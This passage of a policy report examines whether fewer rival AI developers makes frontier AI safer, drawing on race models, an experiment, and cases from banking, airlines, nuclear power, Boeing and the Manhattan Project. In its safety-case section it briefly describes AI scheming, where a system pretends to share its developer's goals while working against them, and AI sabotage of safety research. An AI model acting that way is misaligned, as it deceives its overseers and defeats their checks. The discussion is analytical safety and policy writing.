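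The result depends partly on how safety research works. Gan assumes that progress depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not the amount. Waiting would look better if the amount mattered more, because a developer's computing power keeps growing, or if researchers needed to study dangerous systems before they could learn much about them. Early work seems safer for problems in current models, and later work for problems that depend on designs nobody has invented.

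Promises to devote resources to safety need careful reading for the same reason. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. If a company's computing power quadruples every year, 20% of its 2023 total is less than 0.1% of its 2027 total.

### Proving that a system is safe

Even a developer with plenty of money may not be able to tell when it has done enough. One proposed test is a high-assurance safety case, a structured argument, open to outside audit, that a system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, set the limit at a 0.25% risk over the company's whole lifetime. He gave frontier companies less than a 20% chance of meeting it if, within four years, they built AI that outperformed top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. He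 didn't expect any of them to delay building such a system just because they couldn't make the case.

One obstacle is protecting the company's models from the best hackers of the most capable states. Another is scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developer's goals while working against them. Greenblatt thought that very favourable evidence might lower his estimate of scheming to 3%, but he gave this only about a 15% chance. Even at 3%, the developer would still have to make the risk about twelve times smaller.

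AI labour helps less than one might expect. Greenblatt imagined a quite optimistic scenario in which AI tripled the pace of research for one year and made it ten times faster for another. After losing half the benefit to delays and other difficulties, a company would gain about six extra years of safety work. But five of those years would come from the faster systems, and the company would first need good evidence that those systems weren't sabotaging the research.

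These figures are one researcher's judgement, and part of Greenblatt's pessimism comes from competition. He thought a pause of many years would ruin a company unless its rivals paused too or it had a huge lead. He also thought a relatively responsible company often shouldn't pause, because it could use its AI to reduce the dangers from less responsible ones. A sole developer would have neither reason to continue. It would still face the same technical problems, and its leaders might still be more optimistic than outside experts. Greenblatt doubted that companies would pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year, though he expected some to pause if their leaders put the risk above 50%.

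Early attempts at such arguments have been slow. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says that Anthropic's pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4 took six months and needed information from hundreds of people. The report was 60 pages long and covered nine ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic called such work "uncharted territory" and knew of no similar document from another frontier developer. Later reports should be quicker, but six months is a long time when a leading model can be out of date within a year.

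In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The risk may still have been very low. METR could assess the argument properly only because Anthropic gave it unpublished material, and a developer that no longer needed outsiders' trust could refuse to share such material.

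Companies' safety plans are also an incomplete check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical limits on risk, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. Without these, a company can decide how much safety is enough after it knows the cost.

Anthropic's policy shows that a developer can change its promise of future caution. The company used to commit to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. As GovAI explains, Anthropic now argues that some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The Future of Life Institute wants it to restore the commitment to pause. A sole developer couldn't give the same reason for dropping such a promise, but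 if it found a different reason, fewer people would be in a position to object.

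## Does a developer with a lead slow down?

A developer may always have competitors but still get months or years ahead of the nearest one. A company that is six months ahead can spend that time on testing and still come first, or use it to extend its lead to a year.

The argument that having fewer rivals improves safety depends on the leading company choosing to use its lead for testing. If leaders mostly use a lead to extend it, concentration leaves fewer companies taking risks but doesn't make the leader more careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says a key issue is whether the winner of a race could turn its lead into a decisive advantage. A leader that hopes to do so has a reason not to slow down.

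### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Unlike the static race models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about those profits.

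A firm that develops at full speed adds α to its own profit growth rate and subtracts a smaller amount, β, from its rival's. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both "pace", which means moving up with the threshold at a fraction *g* of full speed, it grows at only *g*(α − β), but without risk. Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to each firm's growth rate. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, compared with racing too.

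These two amounts divide the possible hazards into three regions. If α is 40% a year, β is 30% and the threshold rises at half of full speed, the boundaries are 5% and 20% a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing |
| 5% to 20% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% a year | Pacing |

"Settle into" means that neither firm could gain by changing its own plan alone. When the hazard is low, either firm would abandon a slow pace because it does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the middle region, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. When the hazard is above 20%, a leader gains from spending some time at the safe speed even if its rival never slows down.

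Faster safety research and more patience both make pacing easier to sustain. But a race can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Under the pacing plan, the behaviour of two level firms depends on where they start. If they are below the threshold, they race up to it and then move with it. If they are slightly above it, they both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race for ever, because waiting would cost too much. With a hazard of 8% a year and profits discounted at 12% a year, the formulas put the switch from pausing to racing at about 19 months of full-speed work above the threshold. Safety would need about three years to catch up from there. Developers may therefore keep going even when the danger is obvious, because by then they may be too far above the threshold for stopping to be worthwhile.

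### What a lead changes

In this model, only the more advanced firm's capability creates danger, so a firm that is behind always races to catch up. The leader has to decide whether to let it catch up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a bigger lead can turn a leader that would pause into one that would race, but never the reverse. A leader that slows down must wait for the follower to catch up before the two firms can grow safely together. A bigger lead makes this wait longer, so the leader loses more profit. But if the hazard is above the upper boundary, a leader that has reached the threshold will pace however big its lead is.

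In the middle region, the leader will slow down only if it also believes that its rival will slow down after catching up. In one of the paper's numerical examples, if the rival keeps racing instead, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed down. This loss is small, but it is enough to keep a firm that cares only about profit racing.

### Stopping only if the rival stops

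Some developers describe their own position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes some commitments depend on what competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that this situation has not yet arisen. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

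*Racing to Ruin* models this kind of conditional restraint. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, which it can do only once. Danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends no earlier than the point where a monopolist would have stopped, and no later than the point where a firm would choose to stop if its rival had stopped level with it. A firm can safely stop at that later point because it knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

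Suppose instead that a firm takes time to learn that its rival has stopped. The firm that stopped loses ground while its rival continues, and the disaster can still happen. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If the delay is shorter, the firms enter a war of attrition, in which each would like to stop but wants the other to stop first. Quick detection keeps this war short, because a firm that holds out gains only the ground it covers before learning that its rival has stopped.

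In the paper's main numerical example, with time counted in years, racing can continue forever only if a stop takes more than 15 years on average to be discovered. No AI company could hide a stop for that long, so slow discovery alone may not be the main obstacle to slowing down.

Distrust is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival may be unwilling to stop. In the same example, if news takes two years on average, the only outcome is endless racing when each firm sees less than a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. That threshold depends on the example's assumed hazard of 100% a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. With a hazard of 60% a year, the formulas give a threshold of 38%.

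Faster news can even make stopping harder, up to a point, because each firm has more reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. With about an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop, the firms in the example can stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, but not if it takes between seven months and 2.3 years. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

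*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that a halt ends the danger. If developers kept running dangerous models after they stopped building new ones, they would already face most of the risk, and only the added risk from going further would deter them. A severe danger that was no longer growing would not deter them at all.

### Hidden capabilities

A rival may learn of a developer's advance only when the product appears. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds this delay to its model of two firms that are level with each other. A firm that secretly races for a year while its rival keeps to half speed gains a six-month lead before the rival can respond. The rival may then start racing too, but it can't close the gap.

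The delay caused by secrecy matters only when the hazard is in a middle range, because firms can never sustain a slow pace when the hazard is low and always can when it is high. With the figures used above and a hazard of 6% a year, the firms can keep to a slow pace only if the delay is shorter than about 11 months. At 8%, the limit is about 32 months. So the weaker the reason to slow down, the more the firms need to see of each other's private work. Several proposals for pacing include independent evaluators inside companies, who would shorten the delay.

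### How people play the race

There is little direct evidence of how people behave when they are ahead in a dangerous race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them as competing companies, and analysed the choices of 338 participants.

Every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If the players tied, they shared the prize.

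Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The share was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10% and about 56% in each of the other groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players facing 90% would be more careful than those facing 60%, but they found no clear difference. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race either. The best predictor was the rival's last move, as players were more likely to choose Unsafe after the rival had done so.

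The effect of being ahead or behind depended on what the players had chosen in the previous round. When both had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. If a player who was level had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, a player one step ahead would have a 43% chance and a player one step behind a 57% chance. The result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis didn't control for the player's first move.

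The estimates reverse after a player chose Unsafe in the previous round, and players who were ahead became somewhat more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that ignored these combinations of position and previous choice found no clear effect of position. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data support. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as exploratory because they looked for them after their original predictions had failed.

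The game's rules also limit what it can show about leaders. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so every leader had taken more risks. A real developer might instead lead because it has better researchers or more chips.

The losing player also had a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. It always paid 1.4 units more than Safe in that round, and a player who was sure to lose faced no setback. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, one more Unsafe choice would add ten percentage points to a sure winner's chance of losing more than 100 units. Loss of control of AI is different, because a developer that comes second can still cause a catastrophe and suffer from it.

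The stakes were a few pounds, nobody outside the game could be hurt, and every player had exactly one rival. The experiment can't show what the same people would have done with no competitor or with a lead that nobody could close. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with up to five players, all of them AI language models. The seven models responded differently to being ahead or behind, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some models could reproduce the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so they are a poor substitute for human players and an even poorer one for executives.

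### Three months ahead and two years ahead

The models differ on how the length of a lead affects whether a developer slows down. The table applies three of them to a developer 3 months ahead and one 24 months ahead. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Model | Three months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One eighth of full safety | Full safety |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hazard of 3% a year | Races | Races |
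| The same, hazard of 8% a year | Slows down | Races |
| The same, hazard of 25% a year | Slows down | Slows down |
| *Racing to Ruin*, firms share a market | Stops at a hazard of 74% a year | Stops at a hazard of 42% a year |

The first row assumes that a 24-month lead is just long enough for full safety. In that model, a leader only wants to win, so it gives up any advantage it doesn't need.

In the next three rows, the growth rates and discount rate are the same as before, both developers are at the safety threshold, and the rival is assumed to keep to a safe pace once it catches up. Slowing down is worth 13.3 times current annual profit to a developer with a three-month lead, but only 8.6 times to one with a 24-month lead. At a hazard of 8%, racing for ever is worth 10 times current annual profit to either, so only the developer with the shorter lead slows down.

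In the last row, the rival has already stopped. Each year of work raises the value of the market to the leader by about 30% and can also increase the leader's share. I assume that a three-month lead brings 56% of the market and a 24-month lead brings 88%. A leader with 88% has few customers left to win, so a smaller danger is enough to make it stop.

These answers differ because the models rest on different assumptions about the value of a lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each extra month of lead multiplies profit by the same factor, however far ahead the developer already is. In the market-sharing version of *Racing to Ruin*, the gains from a longer lead eventually run out. A company that mainly sells access to its AI models probably resembles the market-sharing case, so a long lead should make it slow down. A company or state that hopes for a decisive advantage over everyone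 else has more reason to keep up its pace, because the largest reward comes at the end.

A developer that is willing to wait may not have a long enough lead to do so alone. Suppose the leader is already six months of full-speed work above the threshold, so that safety work needs a year to catch up. A developer three months ahead would lose its lead three months into the pause, and the rest of the pause would depend on its rival. A developer 24 months ahead could wait the whole year and still be a year in front. In the 8% case, however, only the developer with the 24-month lead prefers to race.

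A lead of the same number of months can also be a much larger capability gap when progress is faster. In Gan's model of a full-speed takeoff, the second half of the capability gain takes about three months. A three-month lead at that stage could be an enormous gap in capability but would leave very little time for testing.

### What would count as evidence

To learn how developers with a lead behave, outsiders would first need to verify the lead by testing the private models of at least two developers on the same tasks at about the same time. They would also need to know whether the leading developer believed it was ahead.

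Researchers would then need to observe a pause. A late release is weak evidence, because a company can hold back one model while it trains a stronger one. Stronger evidence would be a developer moving computing power from capability research to safety research while it was ahead, with no chip shortage or failed training run to explain the change. The best comparison would follow one developer as its lead grew and shrank. If it slowed down as its lead grew and sped up as its lead shrank, that would support the case for fewer rivals. If its pace stayed the same regardless of its lead, a longer lead would be doing little for safety.

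The leading AI companies are too close on public tests to show what any of them would do with a two-year lead. The United States had a longer lead in another dangerous technology, as the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949.

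## What banks, airlines and power plants show about market power and safety

We can't separate the effect of a lead from everything else going on at the time by studying one case, such as the American atomic monopoly. Economists have much more data on ordinary industries, and have studied how market power or profits relate to risk in thousands of banks, dozens of airlines and about a hundred nuclear reactors. Official investigators have also examined how an aircraft maker, under pressure from its only large rival, built a model of plane that crashed twice.

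### A protected bank has more to lose

Deposit insurance can encourage banks to take risks with other people's money. Governments insure deposits, so depositors have little reason to check whether their bank is careful. If every bank pays the same premium no matter how it lends, the owners of a reckless bank keep the gains from risky loans while the insurer covers most of the losses.

American deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years, until major problems began in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, blamed competition. For decades, US rules had limited who could open a bank and where, which made a bank's charter (its licence to operate) valuable. A bank that failed would lose its charter, so its owners had a reason to be careful. As competition reduced the profits that came with a charter, owners had less to lose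 from failure.

Suppose a bank's owners have invested $5 million. Safe loans would earn them $2 million for certain. Risky loans are equally likely to gain $10 million or lose $20 million, but the owners can lose only their $5 million, and the insurer pays the other $15 million. The risky loans would therefore earn the owners $2.5 million on average, more than the safe ones, even though they lose $5 million on average when the insurer's losses are included. If failure would also cost the owners a charter worth $20 million, the risky loans would lose them $7.5 million on average, and they would choose the safe ones.

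Keeley tested the idea on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. He estimated the value of each company's charter from the ratio of its assets' market value to their book value. Companies with more valuable charters held more capital. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that those depositors thought them safer. Furlong and Kwan (2006) recount in *Sources of Bank Charter Value* that Keeley's average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. Keeley found that charters tended to lose value when states let banks open more branches within their borders, but letting in banks from other states had no statistically significant effect.

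It is hard to tell whether a low charter value leads a bank to take risks or results from them, because investors mark down a bank when they expect its loans to go bad. A high charter value does not guarantee safety. Furlong and Kwan found that by the end of 2003 virtually all publicly traded US bank holding companies were worth more than their owners had invested, but five years later several of the largest needed government help.

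Like a bank with a valuable charter or Olson's settled ruler, a dominant AI developer has a position to protect. But this makes it careful only about failures that could make it lose that position.

### What an expected rescue does

Governments often rescue large banks because their collapse would damage the whole economy. The owners in the example above might think the government would let them keep both their money and their charter after a loss. If they put the chance of such a rescue above 76%, they prefer the risky loans again, because they no longer expect to lose the charter, even though it is as valuable as before.

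Real rescues sometimes wipe out a bank's owners and save only its lenders. That still weakens discipline, because lenders who expect the government to repay them have no reason to charge a reckless bank more. Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016) found, in data from 2007 and 2013, that financial markets rewarded risk-taking at some of the largest US financial institutions. But the effect of expected rescues is hard to isolate. Furlong and Kwan concluded that expected rescues didn't explain the rise in large banks' charter values after 1990.

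A government that depended on a dominant AI developer might also rescue it. A rescue would protect the developer from lawsuits and bankruptcy but not from an AI system that nobody could control, so expecting a rescue would mostly weaken the developer's reasons to prevent harm to others.

### Expensive loans and riskier borrowers

Keeley treated risk as something the bank chooses. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that borrowers choose it too. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more have a stronger reason to take risks.

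Suppose a business borrows $100 and can invest it in a safe project that returns $120 or a risky one that has a 50% chance of returning $130 and otherwise returns nothing. If the project fails, the business goes bankrupt and repays nothing. At 6% interest, the safe project leaves the business with $14 and the risky one with $12 on average, so it chooses the safe project. At 14%, the safe project leaves $6 and the risky one $8 on average, so it chooses the risky one. A bank that charges the higher rate to increase its profit therefore ends up with a loan that goes unpaid half the time.

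Boyd and de Nicoló also reviewed the evidence on competition and bank risk and called it "mixed". In *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007) then tested a model of this kind on about 2,500 US banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. They found that banks facing more competition were less likely to fail.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo combined the two accounts in 2010. In their model, competition lowers interest rates, which makes borrowers safer but also reduces the income from repaid loans that banks use to cover losses on bad ones. Suppose a bank has capital of $5 for every $100 it lends, pays $4 for its funds, and loses half of any loan that defaults. It can survive defaults on about 18% of its loans if it charges 10% interest, but only 12.5% if it charges 6%.

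Adding competitors mainly makes borrowers safer when a market has very few banks, but in a crowded market it mainly removes the profits that cushion banks against loan losses. The risk of bank failure therefore tends to follow a U-shaped curve, lowest somewhere between the two. Leroy and Lucotte list several later studies that found this shape in real data, and others that found competition simply makes banks safer.

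The argument about borrowers applies only loosely to AI. A developer that charged high prices might drive customers to cheap open-weight models that nobody monitors, but high prices would also keep some people from using powerful AI at all. The argument about the profit cushion applies better, because a developer with thin profits has less money to cover surprises, such as a fault that takes a popular model off sale for three months.

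### Few banks can still compete

Much of the disagreement comes from treating concentration and weak competition as the same thing. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine tried to separate them in *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (2006), which covers 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Banking crises were less likely in countries where the three largest banks held more of the industry's assets, but more likely in countries whose rules and institutions obstructed competition, for example by making it hard to open a bank.

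In *Are More Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?*, Cihak, Wolfe and Schaeck (2006) measured competition more directly, by how closely banks' revenue follows their costs. If costs rise by 10%, revenue in a highly competitive market also rises by about 10%, because banks have no spare profit to absorb the increase. A monopolist's revenue doesn't rise. In 38 countries between 1980 and 2003, more competitive banking systems had fewer crises and went longer before having one, even when the analysis controlled for concentration.

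So it seems that having few banks helped but protecting them from competition hurt. A follow-up paper, *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine, 2005), suggested that concentrated systems may be more stable because their banks are larger and spread their loans more widely. A bank that lends to farmers, shops and factories in ten regions can survive a bad harvest in one of them. Size gives an AI developer no similar protection, because a fault in its main model reaches all its customers at once.

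These comparisons rest on a small number of crises in countries that differ in many ways, and the first study's data end a decade before the 2008 crash. The follow-up found no sign that official capital requirements or other prudential rules made crises less likely. It also describes a worry that large banks become too big to discipline and use their influence to shape the rules. Critics of concentrated AI have a similar fear.

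### Airlines that lose money

Airline passengers have even more at stake than bank depositors, yet Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. Passengers can't tell which airlines maintain their engines well, so an airline short of money could spend less on maintenance or training without immediately losing bookings.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for this effect in the records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in one year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the year before. Using the earlier year's profit matters because crashes are expensive, so same-year figures would make it look as though low profits cause crashes. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign airports, Alaskan weather and improvements in technology.

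A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in Rose's data, was associated with an accident rate about 7% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The effect grew larger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, so the same airline tended to have more accidents after its less profitable years. This suggests that the link doesn't arise only because some airlines have good managers who both make money and avoid crashes.

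The result came mainly from smaller airlines. An extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3% fewer accidents at small airlines and roughly 0.4 to 2% fewer at medium-sized ones, but Rose found no clear effect at the largest. Accidents are so rare that she couldn't rule out that the effect was the same in all three groups, so she also examined incidents, meaning hazardous events that stop short of serious harm. The groups clearly differed on this measure, with an extra point of margin associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines but more at large ones. However, airlines report their own incidents, and a careful airline may report more of them.

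Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, may watch them more closely. Either would keep their safety spending steady when profits fell.

Profit isn't the same as market power, since an airline can make money because it is well run, and a protected one can still lose money. Rose wrote that her findings don't count for or against deregulation, which opened US routes to competition from 1978. In her data, accident risk did not rise afterwards. edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger* summarises a review that linked deregulation in American aviation and railways to better long-term safety.

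A later study found a more complicated link between profit and safety. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, he found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its usual target, where a small saving could decide whether managers reached it. For every 10% that an airline missed or beat its target, an accident became 7% less likely.

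Rose's study suggests looking at which AI developers are short of money, as well as how many developers there are. A company that has to impress investors before its next funding round resembles her small carriers, while Google's AI division, which has a rich parent, is closer to the large ones. Madsen's result suggests that even a rich company may be tempted to shorten its tests in the weeks before a launch date or a public share sale.

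### Nuclear plants after deregulation

For about forty years, regulated utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States. Most owned only one or two, and state regulators set prices that covered their costs, so a utility lost little money if its plant ran badly. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies whose revenue depended on market prices. A few companies bought many of the plants, and the three largest eventually controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity.

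Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that stayed with utilities, before and after the sales. An industry-wide change, such as a new national safety rule, would affect both groups, so a change in the gap between them suggests an effect of the sales. The sold plants had fewer unplanned shutdowns, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure among workers. This was even though their generation rose by 10 percentage points over the same period, which meant more running hours in which something could go wrong.

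Hausman (2014) thinks the explanation is the money a plant loses when it shuts down. Once built, a reactor is cheap to run. If a 1,000-megawatt plant sells power for $50 a megawatt-hour and spends $20 to produce it, each day of shutdown costs the owner $720,000. Under the old pricing rules, customers would have paid for much of that. A small fault can keep a plant closed for weeks, so the new owners had a strong reason to maintain their plants well.

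The evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Lei and Tsai, in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned shutdowns. The improvement became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even on Lei and Tsai's figures, the sales don't appear to have made the plants less safe, which was the original fear.

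Fewer companies came to own the plants, so concentration rose in one of this report's senses. It fell in another, because each company had little power to raise the market price and so faced more financial pressure than the utilities had. The plants therefore provide little evidence about what an owner would do without competitors. They do suggest that a profit-seeking company will look after safety when a small failure stops its income.

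The most important risk is a meltdown, and no one can measure it from a few years of minor events. Hausman assumes that minor events and meltdown risk are correlated, but stresses that owners have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe because the law limits what they would have to pay. Her explanation also depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without one, a fault that didn't stop the reactor would cost its owner nothing. She adds that the result may not hold for a plant about to close permanently, because its owner has no future profits to protect.

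Other evidence suggests that outside scrutiny helps. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that US reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later reported fewer safety events. State governments that took part in licensing seem to have contributed to the delays. The pattern held after many controls, but the study can't prove that the extra scrutiny made the reactors safer. After the financial crisis, Wolak and Taylor judged that the US nuclear power industry had a better recent safety record than the US financial industry.

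### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus build nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft that burned much less fuel. The following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing had been considering a new design, which would have taken years longer. It decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, a plane from the 1960s, and its board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011.

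The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down on its own. It relied on a single sensor. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In its final report, published in September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under tremendous financial pressure. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly it, so Boeing's managers had a reason to play down anything new. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic.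 The committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test.

The FAA had to approve the plane, but it had long let Boeing employees do part of the checking. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing's staff were at first responsible for approving 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 they were responsible for 79 of 91. That year Boeing made the software much more powerful, and the inspector general found that Boeing sent the FAA no certification documents describing the change. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess it independently. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

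A few weeks after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. This case counts against the expectation that AI developers will act once a danger becomes visible, because the regulator had already estimated the risk and Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid another crash.

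Boeing's 737 MAX is good evidence that a close rival makes a company hurry. It also fits Polborn's model, in which developers are most reckless when there are exactly two of them. But Airbus worked in the same two-firm market, with the same airlines pressing for cheaper flights, and its A320neo had no comparable disaster. Rivalry gave Boeing a reason to rush, but it was able to do so because the checks on it were weak.

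Having only one rival also softened Boeing's punishment. Airlines couldn't simply move to Airbus, which had already sold its production for years ahead, so most waited for the MAX to return. The grounding, which lasted 20 months in the United States, still cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. Those losses were not enough to fix its factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not replaced four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and also faulted the FAA's supervision.

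### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Market power alone explains little of the difference in safety between banks, airlines and power plants. Three other conditions matter more, and how far AI meets them depends on the kind of harm.

| Case | Does the firm bear the loss? | Are failures visible and repeated? | Does an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Partly, because of insurance and rescues | Single failures are, system-wide crises are rare | Yes, but large banks can influence the rules |
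| Airlines | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear plants | Shutdowns yes, a meltdown only in part | Small faults are, meltdowns are very rare | Yes, and it can close a plant |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Much of it, but years later | Crashes were, the design fault was not | Partly, with Boeing's staff doing much of the work |
| AI: everyday faults | Mostly | Yes | Customers do |
| AI: harm to others | Very little | Sometimes | Rarely |
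| AI: loss of control | Its own share | Only in milder forms | Rarely |

Everyday faults in AI products are the closest match to Hausman's power plants, because they cost the developer money within days and the developer can see what went wrong.

When a developer harms others, it is more like an insured bank, because someone else bears the losses. Keeley's argument then applies only where a court or regulator could take away the developer's market position.

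Loss of control looks like the meltdown in Hausman's caveats, because the developer would bear only part of the damage and a record of minor faults is weak evidence of how likely the worst one is. Airlines learned from frequent near misses. Rose's data for the early 1980s show 87 reported incidents per million departures, more than 25 for every accident. Airlines also flew much the same aircraft from year to year. AI developers replace their models every few months, so the record of an old model is a poor guide to the new one.

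Outside checking is the condition that AI meets least well. A specialist regulator with decades of experience had the power to ground Boeing's 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees still did much of the checking. AI developers rely on their own staff at least as heavily, and no government keeps inspectors in their offices, as the US nuclear regulator does at every working nuclear plant.

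## What governments and companies did with unrivalled power

Boeing had to compete with Airbus, and even a weak regulator could ground its planes. Some organisations have had much less to fear from anyone. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the only competitor it feared had dropped out, and was then the world's only nuclear power for four years. The Soviet nuclear industry had no commercial rivals, no free press and no independent regulator. The English East India Company came to rule the country it traded in.

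Four cases can't show how often this kind of power makes an organisation careless. They are well known partly because they went badly, and other examples would give a different impression. For instance, AT&T ran most of the American telephone network with little competition for much of the twentieth century and had a reputation for reliability. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) suggests reading the bomb's history as an account of someone else's journey through a nearby country, not as a map. Cases like these are more useful for showing what happened to one organisation's reasons for caution as its rivals or critics disappeared.

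### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

Many of the scientists who built the American bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had decided against a full-scale project in 1942, and by the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that it had no bomb. The American project did not then slow down, though it should have if fear of a rival had been the main reason for hurrying. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

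Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory from Britain, sailed back on Christmas Eve 1944. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. In *Rotblat Account*, he tried to explain why the others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide what to do with their work.

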